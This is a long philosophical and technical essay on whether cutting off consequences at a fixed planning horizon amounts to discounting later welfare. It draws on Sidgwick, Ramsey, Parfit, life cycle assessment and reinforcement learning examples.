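# Whether a Finite Planning Horizon Amounts to an Implicit Moral Discount Rate

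## What the question asks, and what Sidgwick, Ramsey and Parfit objected to

A planning horizon is how far ahead a decision-maker works out consequences before choosing. Public bodies set one when they appraise a dam over a fixed number of years, and programmers set one when they write software that plans several moves ahead. Discounting gives later costs and benefits less weight than earlier ones, usually by a fixed percentage a year. Adding up consequences only as far as a horizon gives everything after it a weight of zero, even though a horizon seems only to limit the work, while a discount rate seems to express a view about how much later effects should count. Moral philosophers have objected for more than a century to weights that fall merely because time passes, and it is an open question whether their objection also applies to horizons.

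Suppose a town has to repair the lining of an old waste pit. A cheap lining would save money worth 1 unit of welfare this year compared with a more expensive one, but it would fail in year 120 and poison a well, and the people who drink from it would lose a total of 1,000 units. The expensive lining would hold. An engineer who adds up consequences through year 100 scores the cheap lining at +1 and the expensive one at 0, so she recommends the cheap one. If she had continued to year 120, she would have scored the cheap lining at −999. She never stated that people in year 120 matter less than people now, but her ranking is the same as if she had believed that they don't matter at all.

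No one can plan over an endless future by checking every path. With b options at each step, there are b^T possible paths after T steps. Two options a year for 100 years make about 1.3 × 10^30 paths. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need some forty trillion years, and adding twenty years to the horizon would make the task take about a million times as long. Cleverer methods save much of this work, for instance by merging paths that lead to the same situation. But an endless, undiscounted stream of welfare can also add up to infinity or fail to settle on any total, and then there may be no best option. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains this problem in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the discounting debate published in 2017 as *Discounting for Public Policy*. So a designer ordinarily sets either a horizon, T, or a discount factor, γ, a number slightly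 below 1 that multiplies the weight given to welfare at each step. With γ at 0.99, a benefit of 1 unit a year for ever adds up to 100 units. Either number may be chosen for convenience, but it then affects every comparison the evaluator makes.

### Weights and rates

Both devices can be described by a weight function w(t), which gives how much a unit of welfare at time t counts in the total, with w(0) = 1. The evaluator multiplies the welfare at each step by its weight and adds up the results. (This assumes that welfare at different times can be added, which some philosophers dispute.) The engineer's weights are 1 through year 100 and 0 afterwards. An evaluator who uses a constant γ has weights of γ^t, which shrink steadily and never reach zero.

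The discount rate is the proportional speed at which the weight falls at a given moment, or −w′(t)/w(t). A constant rate r gives w(t) = e^(−rt), so γ = e^(−r), which is close to 1 − r for small rates. At 1 percent a year, the weight in year 120 is about 0.30, and the poisoned well counts for 301 units of harm. At 3 percent it counts for 27. Either figure is more than enough to reject the cheap lining. The engineer would need a rate above roughly 5.8 percent to reach the same recommendation she got by stopping at year 100. Economists often use "discount factor" for the weight itself, as Greaves does, but in sequential decision theory, the study of choices that follow one another, the term means γ.

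It matters a good deal what is being discounted. Economists typically discount commodities, the goods that people buy and sell, while philosophers typically have people's well-being in mind, as Broome observes in *Discounting the Future*. He thinks there are sound reasons to discount most commodities. Frank Ramsey had drawn much the same distinction in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He points out that a person who can borrow and lend at 5 percent must be equally pleased with an extra £1 now and an extra £1.05 next year, because she can exchange one for the other. This does not mean that she cares less about next year's enjoyment, since her spending may change in the meantime and a pound may then do her more or less good.

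Economists now relate the two rates by what they call the Ramsey formula:

consumption discount rate = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate at which the weight on welfare falls over time, and g is the growth rate of average consumption per head. The symbol η measures how quickly the good done by an extra pound falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good to someone who consumes twice as much; if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

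One more unit of consumption at time t adds w(t) × u′(c) to the total, where c is consumption per head at that time and u′(c), its marginal utility, is the welfare that the extra unit produces. If the evaluator discounts welfare, w(t) falls at the proportional rate δ, and if people grow richer, u′(c) falls at the proportional rate ηg. The proportional rate at which a product falls is the sum of the rates for its factors, so the value of an extra unit of consumption falls at the rate δ + ηg, as the formula states. Ramsey never wrote the formula in this form, but rearranging his equation for a community that discounts its own future enjoyment gives it.

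Only δ expresses pure time preference, the practice of giving later welfare less weight just because it is later, so a high discount rate on money is poor evidence of it. In Greaves's comparison of published figures, a French official report of 2005 (the Lebègue report) sets δ at zero for effects within thirty years, but with η at 2 and growth at 2 percent its consumption discount rate is still 4 percent. In 2008 the economist William Nordhaus used the same η and growth with δ at 1 percent, which gives a rate of 5 percent. The Stern Review of 2007, a study of climate change for the British government, set δ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and growth at 1.3 percent, which gives 1.4 percent. Its δ is only 0.1 percentage points above the French report's, but its consumption discount rate is 2.6 points lower.

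The waste pit example measures harm in welfare, which already accounts for the wealth of the people of year 120, so δ is the only part of the discount rate that still applies. If the town measured the harm in pounds instead, and those people were richer, ηg would be a reason to count each pound for less.

### Three objections to counting the date

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement against δ. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) asks how far a utilitarian should consider posterity when its interests conflict with those of people now living. He answers that, from a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He makes one exception, for uncertainty, because we are less sure how our actions will affect later people than how they will affect our contemporaries, and less sure that those later people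 will exist. These two doubts are separate, and neither makes a happy life worth less if somebody does live it. An evaluator may know what a leak would do to anyone who drank the water without knowing whether anyone will live there, or the other way round.

This answer builds on an earlier passage about a single life. Sidgwick holds that a prudent person should regard Hereafter "neither less nor more than Now". She may prefer a present good because it is more certain, or care more about a week ten years off than about this one if by then she will have greater means of happiness or a greater capacity for it. But she may not prefer a good merely because it comes earlier. Sidgwick then extends this reasoning from moments to people. Just as the good of a life consists of goods at different moments, universal good consists of the goods of different individuals, and no individual's good counts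 for more just because it is that individual's. Together, the two claims rule out counting people for less the later they are born.

Sidgwick treats both claims as self-evident, as much so as an axiom about adding equals to equals, and does not prove them. He is somewhat reassured to find similar principles in Samuel Clarke and Kant, but offers little else to a reader who doesn't find the claims self-evident. In a footnote, he says that he compares present and future goods only after fully allowing for how certain each is.

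Ramsey is blunter and argues even less. He asks how much of its income a nation should save, and assumes for simplicity that the community does not discount later enjoyments. He calls such discounting "ethically indefensible" and blames it on "the weakness of the imagination". In the same sentence, he says he will nonetheless include such a rate in some of his later investigations. This is consistent, because he later works out how people who do discount would behave. If they discount enjoyment at less than the rate of interest, their consumption keeps rising. If they discount it at more, they spend their capital and sink towards bare subsistence. Ramsey illustrates with a rate at which enjoyment loses half its weight every hundred years. Even at that rate, the poisoned well of year 120 would keep about 44 percent of its weight.

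Ramsey's community lasts for ever, and in his main case he neither cuts off the sum of enjoyment at a finite date nor discounts it. He supposes that there is a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he calls Bliss, and adds up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of it. This total can be finite because the community can approach Bliss, and the best plan is the one that minimises the total. The method requires strong assumptions. Population is constant, the only inventions are those that accumulated wealth brings about, and no wars or earthquakes destroy the savings. It also demands a very high rate of saving. On his illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admits is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

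He also treats a finite horizon separately from discounting. An individual lives for T years, gives equal weight to enjoyment in all of them, and leaves his heirs whatever capital he thinks necessary. This man saves less than someone who would live for ever. If his life is long enough, he builds up capital at first and spends it down later. So a limited horizon and a discount on enjoyment can both reduce saving, but they are not the same thing. The man's horizon is the end of his own enjoyment, and his bequest takes some account of what comes after. In the engineer's case, by contrast, people will still be drinking from the well after year 100, and her calculation takes no account of them.

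Ramsey had sounded quite different in February 1925, when he gave a talk to the Apostles, a private discussion society at Cambridge. He said that he saw the world in perspective, in time as well as in space, and that the eventual end of all life had almost no present value at compound interest. Dasgupta (2023) reproduces part of the talk in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*. Perhaps Ramsey changed his mind before 1928, or perhaps he wrote more guardedly for a journal. Dasgupta is entirely convinced by a third explanation, from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, that the talk expressed a personal discount rate and the paper dealt with a public one. An after-dinner talk is weak evidence for any of these explanations. Akao's reading does at least make the two statements compatible, since a person can care little about the far future and still think that a nation should not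 base its saving on that attitude.

Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher, turned the objection into a rule. *Energy Policy and the Further Future* criticizes the "social discount rate" that governments apply to all later costs and benefits, including deaths and illnesses. At 5 percent a year, an effect next year counts for about 16,000 times as much as the same effect in 200 years. Parfit holds that a difference in timing is in itself "morally neutral". He grants that it often accompanies differences that do matter, since later effects may be less likely, fall on people who are better off, or cost less to compensate. His rule is to identify which of these is the real reason for giving an effect less weight and to weigh it directly. A rate based on time misstates that reason, and it gives the wrong answer whenever the reason does not vary with time as the rate assumes.

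His example of compensation shows how that can happen. Suppose a policy risks causing genetic deformities, and the government means to pay each affected child a large sum. Providing for a case in twenty years costs less now than providing for one next year, because the money set aside has longer to earn interest. That is a reason to worry less about the later case, as long as the government will in fact pay. If nobody will be able to tell which deformities the policy caused, no one will get compensation and the reason disappears, but an official who had built that reason into a discount rate might never notice.

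Parfit responds in the same way to the fear that, without discounting, the present generation would owe the future unlimited sacrifices. He replies that people with this worry should say that there is a limit to what any generation must give up. Suppose that, with the same sacrifice today, we could prevent either a minor catastrophe fairly soon or a major one much later. Neither choice requires any extra sacrifice, yet a discount rate can favour preventing the minor one. He also notes that people we have special duties to often live near us, and that no one concludes from this that we may care less about the effects of our acts by some percentage for each yard of distance. He concedes at most that a social discount rate might serve as a crude rule of thumb, and one that would often be wrong.

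In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen reports that moral philosophers broadly agree with these three in accepting a δ of zero, but argues that philosophers may have neglected reasons that hold for particular agents.

### Changing only the date

The three texts together suggest a test for pure time preference. An evaluator discounts for time itself if changing only the date of a harm or benefit changes the weight they give it. Its size, likelihood and recipients must stay the same. If the recipients cannot be the same people, there must be the same number of them, just as well off and just as closely tied to whoever is deciding.

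Greaves retells a case, due to the economist Tyler Cowen, in which the same person, Sarah, could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else's welfare would be affected, so the later life seems plainly the better outcome. With a positive δ, however, an evaluator may have to rank it lower. At 1 percent a year and a gap of a hundred years, Sarah's later life would need to contain about 2.7 times as much welfare to rank equally with the earlier one.

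The French report's 4 percent passes this test. Its rate came entirely from the expectation that later people would be richer, so if they are no richer, g is zero and the weight no longer falls. Nordhaus's figures fail the test because his δ of 1 percent remains when growth is zero.

The engineer's sum gives a leak in year 100 a weight of 1 and an identical leak in year 101 a weight of 0. By her arithmetic alone, she fails the test. But under Parfit's rule it matters why she stopped at year 100, and the arithmetic does not show that. She may have thought that the town would dig out the pit within the century, or that no one could forecast the groundwater for longer, or she may only have run out of computing time. The test is whether she would add the leak in year 101 if she learned that it was exactly as large and as likely as the one in year 100. If she would, the cutoff was a stand-in for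 something else, and it remains to ask how good a stand-in it was. If she would not, and can give no other reason, she is excluding the leak only because of its date.

### A standard of what is better, or a procedure for deciding

Her answer also shows whether her horizon is a standard or a procedure. A standard settles which of two outcomes is better, while a procedure is a way of reaching a decision, and the two need not look alike. Sidgwick insists on this distinction for utilitarianism. The general happiness can be the criterion of right action without being what people consciously aim at, and if they would produce more of it by acting from other motives, the criterion favours those motives. He also accepts that practical calculations of happiness have to be inexact, but sees this as no reason not to make them as accurate as the case allows, and he thinks it helps to keep in mind the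 strict calculation one would carry out if one could.

Holding a horizon as a standard amounts to claiming that nothing after year 100 can make an outcome better or worse. This is an extreme form of pure time preference, so the objections of Sidgwick, Ramsey and Parfit apply in full. Someone who uses the horizon as a procedure accepts that the sum over all years is the right measure of how well she chose, but stops at year 100 because going further would take too much effort or she would learn too little from it. By that measure, choosing the cheap lining was a mistake that lost 999 units, and she would regret it if she found out, whereas someone who held year 100 as a standard would see nothing to regret. The case for the procedure is largely factual. It depends on how often stopping at year 100 picks the worse option, how much welfare that loses, and how much effort a longer calculation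 would have taken.

Limits on duty are a separate matter. Greaves distinguishes the theory of the good, which ranks outcomes, from the theory of the right, which concerns what a person must do. The town could agree that the well of year 120 matters as much as anything today and still deny that it owes the people of that year every sacrifice that would help them. To defend that position, it needs a view about how much one generation can be required to give up, but it doesn't need to give later outcomes less weight because of their date.

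An evaluator also cannot defend every omission by calling the horizon a procedure. Suppose the appraisal form ends at year 100, and a geologist tells the engineer about the leak in year 120 before the engineer submits her recommendation. She could add the leak in a minute, with one line. If she still leaves it out, she can no longer cite ignorance or the effort of calculation, and she is treating year 100 as a limit on what matters.

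## The hard cutoff as a set of weights

When the engineer stops at year 100, she is using the simplest weight function there is:

w(t) = 1 for t ≤ T, and w(t) = 0 for t > T

Here T is 100. The weight stays at 1 until that year, so the discount rate, −w′(t)/w(t), is zero. Then the weight drops to 0 all at once. Suppose instead that it fell in a straight line over one year. Halfway through that year, half the weight is left and it is falling by 1 a year, so the rate is 200 percent. With a tenth of the weight left, the rate is 1,000 percent, and it grows without limit as the weight nears zero. A faster drop gives a higher rate at each of these weights, and for an instant drop the rate is infinite.

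Hellweg, Hofstetter and Hungerbühler (2003), in *Discounting and the Environment*, therefore call time limits a special case of discounting, with a rate of zero up to the horizon and of infinity thereafter. They work in life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. "Thereafter" is slightly too strong, because the infinite rate applies only to the step across the horizon. An infinite rate after year 100 would mean that the engineer cares infinitely more about year 101 than about year 102, but her sum includes neither. The rate between those two years is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

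### Whether to call it discounting

Specialists disagree about whether a horizon is discounting at all, and so about whether the moral objections to discounting apply to it. *Evaluation of Long-Term Impacts in LCA* (Hellweg and Frischknecht, 2004), a report on a meeting in Zurich, describes time limits as a common form of implicit discounting. According to *Discounting and life cycle assessment*, a review by Lueddeckens, Saling and Guenther (2021), many later writers on life cycle assessment treat a horizon and a discount rate as equivalent ways of limiting how much the future counts. The review also reports some history that supports them. When specialists first worked out how to assess the warming caused by greenhouse gases, they considered both methods for the same purpose and chose a horizon because it seemed simpler.

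Lueddeckens and colleagues reject the equivalence. They see a horizon as a boundary of the study, much like a decision to leave out minor emissions. Analysts can set it by a common standard, such as how long an effect lasts or a political target. They argue that nobody can standardise a discount rate, because it expresses how much a particular decision-maker values effects at different times. People do arrive at the two numbers differently, but this doesn't change the sum. A 100-year horizon removes the poisoned well whether it comes from a standard or the engineer picked it herself. The choice of standard also matters, because a horizon that lasts as long as the effect leaves nothing out, while one that ends with a political target leaves out everything later, even though the existence of a target is no evidence that later harm will be small.

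In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise reward, "discounting" often refers only to the use of a discount factor, γ. Shao (2025) says in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that a finite horizon avoids "discounting bias", the tendency of a discount factor to favour early rewards over late ones, and that it suits tasks with a known endpoint or a fixed length.

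Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for completing a task and nothing for failing. A quick route takes 10 steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time, and a careful route takes 40 steps and succeeds 90 percent of the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the quick route scores about 0.72 and the careful one about 0.60, so the robot learns the route that fails more often. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this bias towards early success in tasks that can end early, and notes that setting γ to 1 removes it. If every attempt lasts equally long and the reward comes only at the end, γ shrinks all the scores by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. With a horizon of 50 steps and no discounting, the routes score 0.8 and 0.9, so the more reliable route ranks first. But with a horizon of 30 steps, the careful route scores zero,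 less than it would under any positive γ.

So Shao's remark holds when the horizon comes no earlier than the end of the task. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats discounting as optional in a task that ends, and calls the discount factor part of the objective. A chess game ends, so a horizon at its last move only describes the game. But people will keep drinking from the town's well after year 100, so the engineer changes her objective by ending her plan there, just as she would by choosing a discount factor.

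Shao is right that the engineer shows no bias towards earlier years between now and year 100, and Hellweg and colleagues are right that she discounts more steeply than any finite rate would between year 100 and year 101.

Analysts who use a 100-year limit give full weight to effects that people now alive may experience and none to effects on people born long afterwards. Hellweg and colleagues find this ironic, because people generally accept discounting within a generation, while ethicists object to discounting between generations when its only basis is time preference. The researchers find the practice easy to understand, since most people care more about those they know, but they still recommend setting pure time preference to zero.

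A cutoff on effects can also look like ordinary discounting when the weights are applied to emissions instead. Hellweg and Frischknecht report that at the Zurich meeting Olivier Jolliet proposed a strict 100-year limit for both emissions and their effects. An analyst would follow carbon dioxide emitted today for 100 years and carbon dioxide emitted in year 20 for 80 years, and would assign no impact to emissions in year 100. If a tonne of some pollutant did the same harm every year, the weight on emissions would fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the 100 years. The discount rate on emissions would be 1 percent a year at the start, 5 percent in year 80 and 100 percent in year 99, even though the weight on harm itself stayed constant until the cutoff.

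### A landfill that leaks for thousands of years

Hellweg and colleagues applied different discount rates to the pollution from slag, the solid residue of burning waste. Burning a kilogram of average Swiss waste leaves about 200 grams of slag, which goes to a landfill. They used a geochemical model to estimate how much cadmium and copper would leak from the slag into groundwater over several thousand years. The harm from a leak depends on how polluted the groundwater already is, so they considered three scenarios: current trends continue, the use of these metals rises and then stays constant, or the use of heavy metals falls dramatically. They converted the leaks into ecopoints, a Swiss unit for comparing different kinds of environmental damage, and added them up at discount rates between −10 and +10 percent.

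| Impact per kilogram of waste (ecopoints) | No discounting | 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cadmium from the slag | 210 to 8,100 | 2 to 6 |
| Copper from the slag | 4,000 to 14 million | 19 to 42 |

The rest of the process, including the incinerator, transport and the disposal of filter ash, scores between 590 and 1,120 ecopoints. Without discounting, slag is therefore the main environmental problem of burning waste, but at a rate of 1 percent it is a minor one. Hellweg and colleagues found that even rates below 1 percent reduce the landfill's score significantly. Revisiting the case, Lueddeckens and colleagues point out that the leaching intensifies only after about 1,000 years. By then, a rate of 1 percent reduces the weight to about 0.00005. At 0.1 percent, the weight is still 0.37 in year 1,000 but falls below 0.02 by year 4,000.

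These figures also limit how much harm an analyst with a 100-year cutoff could count. At a discount rate of 1 percent, anything that leaks in the first century keeps at least 37 percent of its weight. Both metals together score at most 48 ecopoints at that rate, so their undiscounted harm in the first century cannot be more than about 130. The analyst would therefore conclude that the slag matters much less than the rest of the process, which scores at least 590. If she counted every year in full, the slag would score 4,210 or more. Her cutoff gives every year of the first century equal weight, but it leads her to the same conclusion as a 1 percent discount rate.

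The totals are rough. The highest figure for copper is 3,500 times the lowest, and Hellweg and colleagues simplified the calculation by choosing a scoring method that they admit was obsolete. But the problem also occurs in other models. At the Zurich meeting, Mark Huijbregts compared calculations of how about 1,000 substances persist and spread in the environment over 100 years and over unlimited time. For metals, the results differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

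### When the sum ends because nobody follows

A sum that stops at T leaves out nobody's welfare if nobody lives after T. Nakano and Nishimura (2025), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, ask how many generations a society should plan to have. Their planner decides how much each generation consumes and also which generation, N, will be the last. Without discounting, she maximises

V = log c₀ + log c₁ + … + log c_N

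where c is the consumption of a generation. The formula follows critical-level utilitarianism, the view that a life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds a set threshold. The scale puts that threshold at a consumption of 1, where the logarithm is zero, so any generation that consumes less lowers the total.

In the simplest version of the model, the society lives off a stock of 150 units that never grows, and the best plan divides it equally. With 55 generations, each consumes about 2.7 units and V is 55.2. With 100 generations, each consumes 1.5 and V falls to 40.5, and with 200 it is below zero. The best plan ends after 55 generations. A fifty-sixth generation would still live above the threshold, but giving it a share would reduce the value of the others' lives by slightly more than its own lives would add.

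A planner who expected society to continue could use the same formula as a cutoff, giving generations up to N a weight of 1 and later generations a weight of 0. In Nakano and Nishimura's model, however, N is the last generation that will exist, and they describe a finite horizon as a conscious decision to stop having children.

Both readings fit the same sum, but they differ on whether generation N + 1 exists. A planner who is discounting gives no weight to the welfare of a generation that will exist, whereas one who is choosing how long the society lasts leaves nobody out, because no later generation will exist. This matters in practice because the model requires the planner to use up the whole stock by the end of generation N. That wastes nothing if no one comes afterwards, but any later people would have nothing to live on, and the sum would not include their loss.

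To defend a cutoff in this way, a planner needs a reason to believe that people will stop being born at T or that the world will end then. The engineer has no such reason. Her appraisal form ends at year 100, but people will still be drinking from the well in year 120.

### A billion deaths just past the horizon

Suppose one policy would give a single person a cold in year 100, and another would kill a billion people in year 101. The cold reduces welfare by 0.01 units, and each death reduces it by 40. An evaluator who stops at year 100 scores the first policy at −0.01 and the second at 0, so she chooses the second. She would do the same if it killed ten billion people, or everyone alive, because her sum excludes everything after year 100.

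Under exponential weights, by contrast, the weight on year 101 is γ times the weight on year 100. The discounting up to year 100 applies to both policies and cancels out, so the evaluator will avoid the deaths as long as 40 billion units multiplied by γ is more than 0.01. When γ is 0.99, the product is about four trillion times that threshold. She would be indifferent only if γ were 0.00000000000025.

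Exponential weights also lead to bad results if the gap is long enough. At the same γ of 0.99, a billion deaths count for less than the cold if they come about 2,900 years after it, which is the kind of conclusion Parfit objected to. But however long the gap, a large enough number of later deaths will still outweigh the cold. Under a hard cutoff, deaths past the cutoff never outweigh it, no matter how many there are, even if they come only a year later.

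This makes the cutoff incompatible with the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for at least one person and worse for no one. Suppose two policies have identical effects through year 100, but one gives everybody a better life from year 101 onwards. The engineer scores them as equal, and she would rank the worse policy higher if it produced even a tiny saving before year 100.

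People whose lives span the horizon can fare worse than that. Suppose a woman lives from year 70 to year 130, and an option gives her 1 extra unit of welfare in year 99 but takes away 10 in year 103. Her life as a whole is 9 units worse, but the engineer counts only the gain of 1. If everyone affected is in the same position, the engineer will recommend an option that is worse for all of them.

A cutoff has an advantage over exponential weights in that it counts all welfare before the horizon equally. Suppose one generation has 8 units of welfare in year 20 and another has 5 in year 80. If they swapped places, the engineer's total would still be 13, which is the impartiality that Sidgwick asked for. With exponential weights and γ at 0.99, the swap would lower the total from about 8.8 to 7.7, because the better-off generation would come later. The engineer's impartiality ends at the horizon,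 though. If the 8 units fall in year 80 and the 5 in year 120, a swap lowers her total from 8 to 5.

Exponential weights avoid the cutoff's violation of the Pareto principle after T, because every year keeps a positive weight and an improvement in any year raises the total. However, no two years count equally. If the future has a known, finite length, an evaluator can avoid both problems by giving every year a weight of 1.

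### Splitting a comparison at the horizon

Despite these faults, a cutoff often leads to the right choice. To see when, take any two options and subtract the second's value from the first's, separately for the years up to T and the years after it. Call the early difference E and the late difference, or tail difference, L. With equal weights for all years, the first option is better if E + L is positive and worse if it is negative, but an evaluator with a cutoff looks only at E.

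Dropping the tail leaves the ranking of the two options unchanged exactly when E + L has the same sign as E:

- If E is positive, L must be greater than −E.
- If E is negative, L must be less than −E.
- If E is zero, L must be zero too.

So the cutoff does no harm if the option that is better in the early years is also better in the later years, or is worse then by less than its early advantage. For the cheap lining compared with the expensive one, E is +1 and L is −1,000, so the engineer gets the ranking wrong. If L had been only −0.5, she would have been right to recommend the cheap lining, even though she never considered the leak. When the later years reverse the ranking, the loss from ignoring them is |L| − |E|, which here is 999.

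The total amount of welfare after T does not appear in this condition. The town may last for ten thousand years and hold far more welfare after year 100 than before it, but most of that later welfare will be the same whichever lining the engineer chooses, so it cancels out. Subtracting year by year before adding also helps with an endless future, where the total for each option may be infinite. The sum of the differences is finite as long as the two futures eventually become identical or the gap between them shrinks fast enough.

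Whether a cutoff can change a ranking depends on what is being compared. The ecoinvent database, a widely used source for life cycle assessments, separates landfill emissions in the first 100 years from those over about 60,000 years, the estimated time until Switzerland's next ice age. Hellweg and Frischknecht report that Gabor Doka, who built the database's landfill model, told the Zurich meeting that long-term emissions were very relevant to waste disposal but of limited importance for the other processes in the database. For most of those other processes, a 100-year cutoff is unlikely to change a ranking. It could change one for waste disposal, because newer ways of treating waste with heat can prevent long-term leaks but use more energy now, so E counts against them and L in their favour. Hellweg and colleagues cite a comparison of treatment processes in which the ranking depended entirely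 on the discount rate.

With more than two options, the one that leads at the horizon T (year 100) is still the best overall if no rival gains more on it afterwards than that rival trailed by at T. Suppose three options score 10, 9 and 2 up to T, and 0, 3 and 5 after it, for totals of 10, 12 and 7. The second option overtakes the first because it trailed by 1 at T and then gains 3. The third gains the most after T but still comes last, because it trailed by 8 and gains only 5.

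When outcomes are uncertain, L is the expected difference, and an evaluator who stops at T has not worked it out. She needs some other reason to think it is small, and discounting supplies one. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after the first H steps add up to at most γ^H/(1 − γ). *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this limit to bound the error from stopping early. With γ at 0.99, the limit is about 37 after 100 steps and 0.004 after 1,000. An evaluator who finds a difference larger than this limit before H can stop there without changing her discounted ranking.

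Without discounting, there is no such limit. Two options can differ by as much as 1 unit in every later step, so the tail difference can be as large as the number of steps that remain. An evaluator who says the tail is too small to matter may be relying on a γ that made it small, and if so, she has to defend that γ. Otherwise she needs evidence about the options themselves, such as a survey showing that both linings will outlast the poison, or an estimate of the town's state at year 100 under each option.

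## Exponential decay, and the rate a cutoff corresponds to

A constant discount factor γ sets no last year, but its weights shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, which makes it possible to work out roughly how far ahead an evaluator with a given γ looks. Call the total S:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying every term by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting leaves S − γS = 1, so

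S = 1/(1 − γ)

The weights from step n onwards are the original series multiplied by γ^n, so they add up to γ^n/(1 − γ). The share of the total weight that remains after the first n steps is therefore γ^n.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis about agents that learn to act in unknown environments, uses this share to define an effective horizon. The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps after which at most a chosen share ε of the weight remains. Under a constant γ, that number is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up.

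| γ | Total weight | Steps until 5 percent remains | Steps until 1 percent remains | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 29 | 44 | 0.003 percent |
| 0.99 | 100 | 299 | 459 | 37 percent |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 90 percent |

When γ = 0.99, the total weight is 100, but a horizon of 100 steps leaves out more than a third of that weight. An evaluator who wants to cover 95 percent of it has to look about 300 steps ahead.

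Under a constant γ, the effective horizon is also the same at every step. With γ at 0.99, it is 299 steps today and will still be 299 steps in fifty years. With a cutoff at one fixed date, the effective horizon shrinks as the date approaches. By Leike's formula, 95 percent of the weight lies in the next 95 steps when 100 remain, and in the next 19 when 20 remain.

Leike shows that, with rewards between 0 and 1, an evaluator who plans only as far as the effective horizon misjudges a plan's discounted value by at most a fraction ε of the largest possible total. That error can still be large compared with the difference between two options. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, about 95 percent of the weight falls within the first hundred years, but the poisoned well in year 120 is still reason enough to reject the cheap lining.

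### Dictatorship of the present

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky thinks that exponential weights neglect the distant future in a more basic way. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), she describes the future as an endless list of generations, each with a level of welfare between 0 and 1. A rule for ranking such lists is a "dictatorship of the present" if, whenever it ranks one list above another, there is some generation after which the welfare levels in both lists could be replaced with any others without changing the ranking.

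Chichilnisky gives a short proof that exponential weights fit this definition in *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997). Let m be A's lead over B in discounted welfare. The replacement that hurts A most gives all its later generations a welfare of 0 and all of B's a welfare of 1. If the cut comes after K steps, A loses at most γ^K/(1 − γ) and B gains at most the same amount. So A stays ahead as long as

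2γ^K/(1 − γ) < m

The left side shrinks towards zero as K grows, so some K always satisfies this. With γ at 0.99 and a lead of 1 unit, 528 steps are enough. If the lead is only 0.01, it takes 986.

The date therefore depends on the two lists, and no single date works for every pair. If A and B differ only in generation 2,000, their ranking depends on that generation. Under a hard cutoff, the same date, T, works for every comparison. A cutoff also meets Chichilnisky's definition, and it fits her informal description of a rule that disregards everybody's welfare from some generation on better than exponential weights do. She separately requires that a rule's total rise whenever any generation becomes better off, which rules out a cutoff for the same reason the Pareto principle does.

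The label "dictatorship" covers both exponential weights, which let any generation decide some comparisons, and a cutoff, which gives no weight to any generation after T. This makes it a harsh word for exponential weights. Ng (2003) also objects to it in *Appropriate discounting of future utilities need not be the dictatorship of the present*.

The proof also needs a ceiling on welfare, as Chichilnisky points out. Without one, a large enough harm could overturn a ranking no matter how late it came, just as enough later deaths could outweigh the cold. Suppose no year can hold more than 400 billion units of welfare, or 40 units each for ten billion people. With γ at 0.99, nothing that happened to those people after about 3,640 years, including their extinction, could overturn a lead of 0.01 units.

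Chichilnisky's remedy is to add a second term to the discounted sum, one that depends only on the very long run, such as the level at which welfare eventually settles. She shows that, under some technical conditions, every rule that avoids both a dictatorship of the present and a dictatorship of the future has this form. The second term would count a permanent loss, such as the extinction of a species that people would have valued for ever, but it gives no weight to anything that affects only a finite number of generations. A well that stays poisoned for a few centuries would therefore count only in the discounted sum.

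### Paying for ever to avoid paying now

Exponential weights can also lead an evaluator to put off a worthwhile task indefinitely. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that has six possible positions, numbered 0 to 5. It starts at 0 and its goal is at 5. At each step it moves one position left or right, and a move from position x incurs a penalty of x + 1. If it tries to move left from 0, it stays there and incurs a penalty of 1. Once it reaches the goal, it incurs no further penalties.

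Going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 costs 1 at every step, for ever. Without discounting, the robot should obviously go. With γ at 0.9, however, staying costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while going costs

1 + 2(0.9) + 3(0.9)² + 4(0.9)³ + 5(0.9)⁴ ≈ 11.4

So the robot stays. At the next step the two figures are the same, so it stays again, and it never reaches a goal five moves away. It would go if the discount factor γ were above about 0.916. At 0.99, for example, the penalty is 100 for staying and 14.6 for going, so the robot goes.

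Georgiev and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a robot can reach its goal but can also go round in a circle, then for some set of costs and some γ the best discounted plan never reaches the goal. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. They accept that a carefully chosen γ could avoid the problem, but they consider this fragile. They would rather measure costs in real quantities such as time or energy and add them up without discounting until the task ends.

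A short horizon produces the same failure. A robot that doesn't discount but always plans 14 steps ahead compares a cost of 14 for staying with a cost of 15 for going, so it stays forever. It would go if it planned 16 steps ahead.

The robot bears its own losses, but in public decisions the later losses often fall on different people. A town might keep its waste pit safe by pumping out water, losing 1 unit of welfare a year for ever, or it might clear the pit over five years, losing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units in successive years. It would choose to pump if γ were 0.9, or if it always planned only 14 years ahead. Every later generation would then lose welfare to pumping that the first could have made unnecessary by clearing the pit.

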